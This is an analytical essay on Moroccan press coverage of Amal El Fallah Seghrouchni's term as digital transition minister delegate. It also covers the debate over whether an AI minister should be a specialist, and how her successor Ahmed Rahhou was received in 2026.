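Faouzi's coverage was the warmest. His headline called El Fallah Seghrouchni "Morocco's AI Trailblazer", and he described her record as impressive, citing her positions, publications and doctoral students but quoting no colleague, official or critic. الفاسي went slightly further and concluded that her experience made her "a qualified candidate" for the ministry. That conclusion rests on the same kind of career details, some of which the profile gets wrong.

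Other outlets barely discussed her. The New Arab mentioned her job at AI Movement but said nothing more about her. The only analyst it quoted, Hicham Mouatadid, praised the king's ability to "steer the ship of the state". Menas Associates commented on several of the new ministers but merely named Seghrouchni, whom it called "Amal Falah Zagroshni".

The opposition criticism of the government in coverage of the reshuffle was not about El Fallah Seghrouchni. Kasraoui recalled complaints by the Justice and Development Party about earthquake rebuilding in September 2024 and by the Popular Movement about fuel prices in 2022, both made before the appointment.

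Seghrouchni was also easy to overlook in the weeks that followed. La Vie Éco's *Government*, a friendly account of how the 14 newcomers had started work, described seven of them and left her out. Her portfolio had no emergency comparable to the crisis in the medical faculties, which the ministers for health and higher education had to resolve, or the talks the education minister had to open with the unions.

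### Compared with the others appointed that day

Mohamed Saad Berrada, the new education minister, was received less favourably. Menas Associates wrote that his appointment "raised a few eyebrows" because he was an engineering graduate with little political experience or expertise in education. It also noted that he was very close to Akhannouch and had joined the board of Akhannouch's company Afriquia Gaz in 2020.

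| Appointee | Field | What the coverage stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Seghrouchni | Digital transition | Her career in AI (Faouzi, The New Arab) |
| Azzedine El Midaoui | Higher education | A respected professor with no political experience (The New Arab) |
| Mohamed Saad Berrada | Education | Closeness to Akhannouch, and limited experience of politics and education (Menas Associates) |
| Amine Tahraoui | Health | Former employee of Akhannouch's Akwa Group (The New Arab) |
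| Karim Zidane | Investment | A Moroccan from the diaspora (La Vie Éco) |

Seghrouchni probably had no more political experience than Berrada, since her profiles mention no elected or party office. But she clearly knew her field, and the coverage did not link her to Akhannouch's businesses. The New Arab did not present El Midaoui's inexperience as a problem, which suggests that reporters forgave a lack of political experience more easily in someone who knew the subject.

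Other explanations are possible, though. Education was a large ministry with restless unions, so its minister was bound to attract more attention than a minister delegate with a small department. Mezzour had also been an academic, so Seghrouchni's background was not new to the post. And the criticism of Berrada comes from a single remark in a consultancy's newsletter, made without identifying the critics. Seghrouchni's expertise may well have protected her from criticism, but there is too little coverage to prove it.

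No commentator is known to have objected at the time that she lacked political or administrative experience. There were grounds for the objection, since running a research centre had not required her to win a dispute with another ministry or get a bill through parliament.

### Should a specialist be the minister?

Moroccan commentators did not openly debate whether the post needed an AI specialist until October 2026, when Ahmed Rahhou replaced El Fallah Seghrouchni. The argument for a specialist comes mostly from Rahhou's critics, who complained that he was not an AI expert. Le360 reported their complaint in order to answer it, so only an outline of their reasoning is available.

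Suppose, for example, that a company offers the ministry a program that approves or refuses permit applications, and advertises that it agrees with human officials 95 per cent of the time. If officials approve 95 of every 100 applications, a program that approves everything would agree with them just as often, but it would miss all five applications they would have refused. A minister who has worked in AI is likely to ask about those five without being prompted by an adviser.

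In *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي ضرورة سياسية أم ترف حكومي؟*, an opinion piece for the news site Cawalisse, Abdou Hakki (2026) asked who would answer for an algorithm's mistakes, whether citizens could contest an automated decision, and whether anyone could audit the government's systems. He also asked what data the systems were trained on and which country the servers were in. A researcher would find it harder to accept vague answers to most of these questions, though Hakki did not argue that the minister had to be one.

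A specialist may also be taken more seriously abroad, where AI ministers meet scientists and companies as well as diplomats. Seghrouchni could draw on her own work when discussing AI. None of the commentators in the October debate seems to have emphasized this advantage.

The opposing case was more developed. Wadie El Mouden, writing for Le360, accepted that AI demands advanced scientific skills but did not think the minister had to be an AI researcher to draw on them. In his view, a minister has to understand what is at stake, choose capable people, make decisions and get results, and should leave the design of algorithms to experts.

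In *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي ليست ترفا؟*, an opinion piece for Hespress, Mohamed Chakour (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from foreign examples, arguing that the leading countries had succeeded because they treated AI as an institutional matter before a technical one. In 2017, the United Arab Emirates appointed a 27-year-old man as minister of state for AI, and many people questioned the point of the job. A national strategy, a specialised university and the Falcon language model followed. Saudi Arabia instead created an authority for data and AI, whose board the crown prince chairs.

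The Emirati case also supports El Mouden's view. Ali Benhrar (2026) reports in *المغرب يدخل نادي وزارات الذكاء الاصطناعي وسط تباين النماذج الدولية*, a Hespress comparison of AI ministries, that the ruler of Dubai cited the new minister's success in leading the World Government Summit and the country's AI strategy, which are a manager's credentials. But the Emirates also had money and a leadership that wanted the programme, so it is hard to tell from its progress how much the minister's own background contributed.

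The argument for appointing a manager is strong in Morocco's case because the digital minister depended so heavily on other departments. The interior ministry does not have to adopt a better permit program just because the digital minister asks a brilliant question about the current one. The argument is weaker as a criticism of Seghrouchni in particular, since a manager would have had the same limited powers as minister delegate.

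### Judgements during her term

It is not clear how members of parliament rated her. In June 2026 she gave a long written answer to a question from one member, Brahim Aaba, but such questions are routine scrutiny and do not show whether he was satisfied. There may have been sharper exchanges.

The press was interested in AI but did not necessarily take a view of El Fallah Seghrouchni herself. L'ECO Business (2025) devoted a special issue to the national AI conference that her ministry organised that July, with articles on 13 themes, including schools, hospitals, farms and ministries. Its editorial called the moment a turning point for civilisation and said that AI would disrupt how people work, whereas earlier digitisation had put existing procedures on computers. The ministry could be pleased with this much coverage, but the enthusiasm was for the technology, and an editorial written for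 the conference could not assess its results.

Eight months later, Lodj (2026), whose website also carries L'ECO Business, was less flattering. On its March 2026 cover, it wrote that Europe was regulating AI, France was debating it and Morocco was hesitating, while the platforms advanced. Seghrouchni had presented her AI roadmap only two months before. Lodj did not name her, and the whole government or parliament could just as well be at fault for hesitating over regulation. But the line does suggest that the roadmap had not convinced everyone that Morocco had made up its mind.

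### Geneva and the Africa Next award

Two international events in her last months in office brought Seghrouchni good publicity in Morocco. On 6 July 2026 she attended the opening in Geneva of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day United Nations meeting with representatives from more than 170 countries. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026), the agenda included child protection, the safety of AI systems, and developing countries' access to data, computing power and skills. Morocco's delegation also included its ambassadors to the UN in Geneva and New York.

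She met Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, on the sidelines. They discussed research, training, start-ups, AI in public services and technological sovereignty, and said they wanted partnerships that would transfer skills and build local capacity. La Nouvelle Tribune reported no signed agreement or new funding.

Her long career in Paris may have helped at that meeting, but the report includes no comment about her from Le Hénanff or any other foreign delegate. Its explanation of why Morocco took part comes from the ministry. So many countries attended that an invitation was not a special distinction. The visit is evidence that she represented Morocco at a suitable level, but not of how much influence she had there.

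Seghrouchni received an "African Excellence Award" for AI, digital sovereignty and public innovation in Paris on 3 September, as part of the 2026 Africa Next Awards. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Africa Next Awards 2026* (2026) said the prize recognised her career and her work on digital transformation, the administration and AI. *Morocco’s Digital Minister Wins African Excellence Award for AI, Digital Sovereignty* (Afeznaoui, 2026) gave similar reasons, citing a statement from Seghrouchni's own ministry.

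It is unclear who gives the award. La Nouvelle Tribune named no organiser, jury, selection criteria or rival candidates, and most of its report was about the ministry's programmes. Some of these were unfinished, including the administrative reform plan, and the goal of training 100,000 people a year in digital skills was set for 2030.

There is no sign that independent experts chose the winner and published their reasons, so this award is best treated as a friendly gesture towards a prominent African minister rather than an assessment of her results. It came 20 days before the election, when the publicity was useful, although there is no evidence that the timing was deliberate. It evidently did not secure her a place in the next government.

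### Was Rahhou fit to succeed her?

Rahhou's appointment on 16 October 2026 caused a public argument about qualifications, which El Fallah Seghrouchni's apparently had not. Some of the argument was about the ministry itself. Chakour described Hespress readers filling the comment sections with surprise that a country short of jobs and good health care needed an AI ministry. Some thought having both a minister and a minister delegate wasted public money. Chakour disagreed, but thought they were partly expressing a justified weariness with government posts that have no visible effect.

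Critics of Rahhou himself objected that he was 68 and not an AI specialist. The objection to his age is weak. As El Mouden argued in Le360, AI changes quickly and everyone in the field has to keep learning, but that doesn't mean only the young can run AI policy.

The second complaint is true but can give the wrong impression of his career. Rahhou trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and at France's national telecommunications school. *أحمد رحو .. رجل الاقتصاد والمنافسة يقود أول وزارة للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Hespress profile by Toufik Boufertih (2026), reported that he began as head of the computing department at the airline Royal Air Maroc and worked as an information systems specialist in the mid-1980s. He later ran the food company Lesieur Cristal and, from 2009, the bank CIH, which launched its mobile app in 2014 under his leadership. He was then ambassador to the European Union,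 and chaired the Competition Council from 2021.

Rahhou had managed computer systems and large organisations but had not done research in AI. Boufertih saw the choice as a sign that the state wanted to move from updating its technology to reforming how the whole administration is governed. Rahhou's experience was arguably more relevant to that reform than Seghrouchni's, but it gave him less basis for judging a new AI system himself.

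The columnist Karim Boukhari welcomed him for his seniority. In Le360's *La victoire de l'IA*, a satirical column narrated by an AI, the narrator celebrates getting its own minister, a "heavyweight" of the senior civil service, and takes this as proof that people finally take it seriously. The joke is a little unfair to Seghrouchni, herself an AI specialist, but it reflects how status works in Rabat, where a well-known administrator with a full ministry could count for more than a distinguished scientist with a delegated one. Boukhari was also scathing about administrative reform, which he said had dragged on for decades with almost no result, while the public still had to chase official stamps.

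Direct comparisons between the two ministers are hard to find, even though a day after a researcher had handed over the job, El Mouden asked whether an AI minister had to be a researcher. In *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an opinion piece for Hespress, Abdellatif Majdoub (2026) mentioned Mezzour and Seghrouchni to show that the ministry's work was not new, and asked whether anything beyond its name and structure had changed. Benhrar cited Seghrouchni's remarks to parliament about exporting AI systems instead of importing them as evidence of Morocco's ambitions.

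People probably received Seghrouchni and Rahhou differently partly because the post's title had changed. Rahhou's new title began with AI, so people were more likely to ask what he knew about it, whereas Seghrouchni's expertise seemed like a bonus because her title did not mention AI.

Hakki and Majdoub proposed judging the ministry by its effect on public services. Hakki wrote that citizens would ask whether they got documents faster, queued less and no longer had to give the same paper to several offices, rather than count the ministry's conferences, agreements or laboratories. Majdoub warned that people could end up waiting on a website that keeps failing instead of at a counter. Rahhou had been in office for only four days when El Mouden defended him, so neither his critics nor his supporters had such results to cite.
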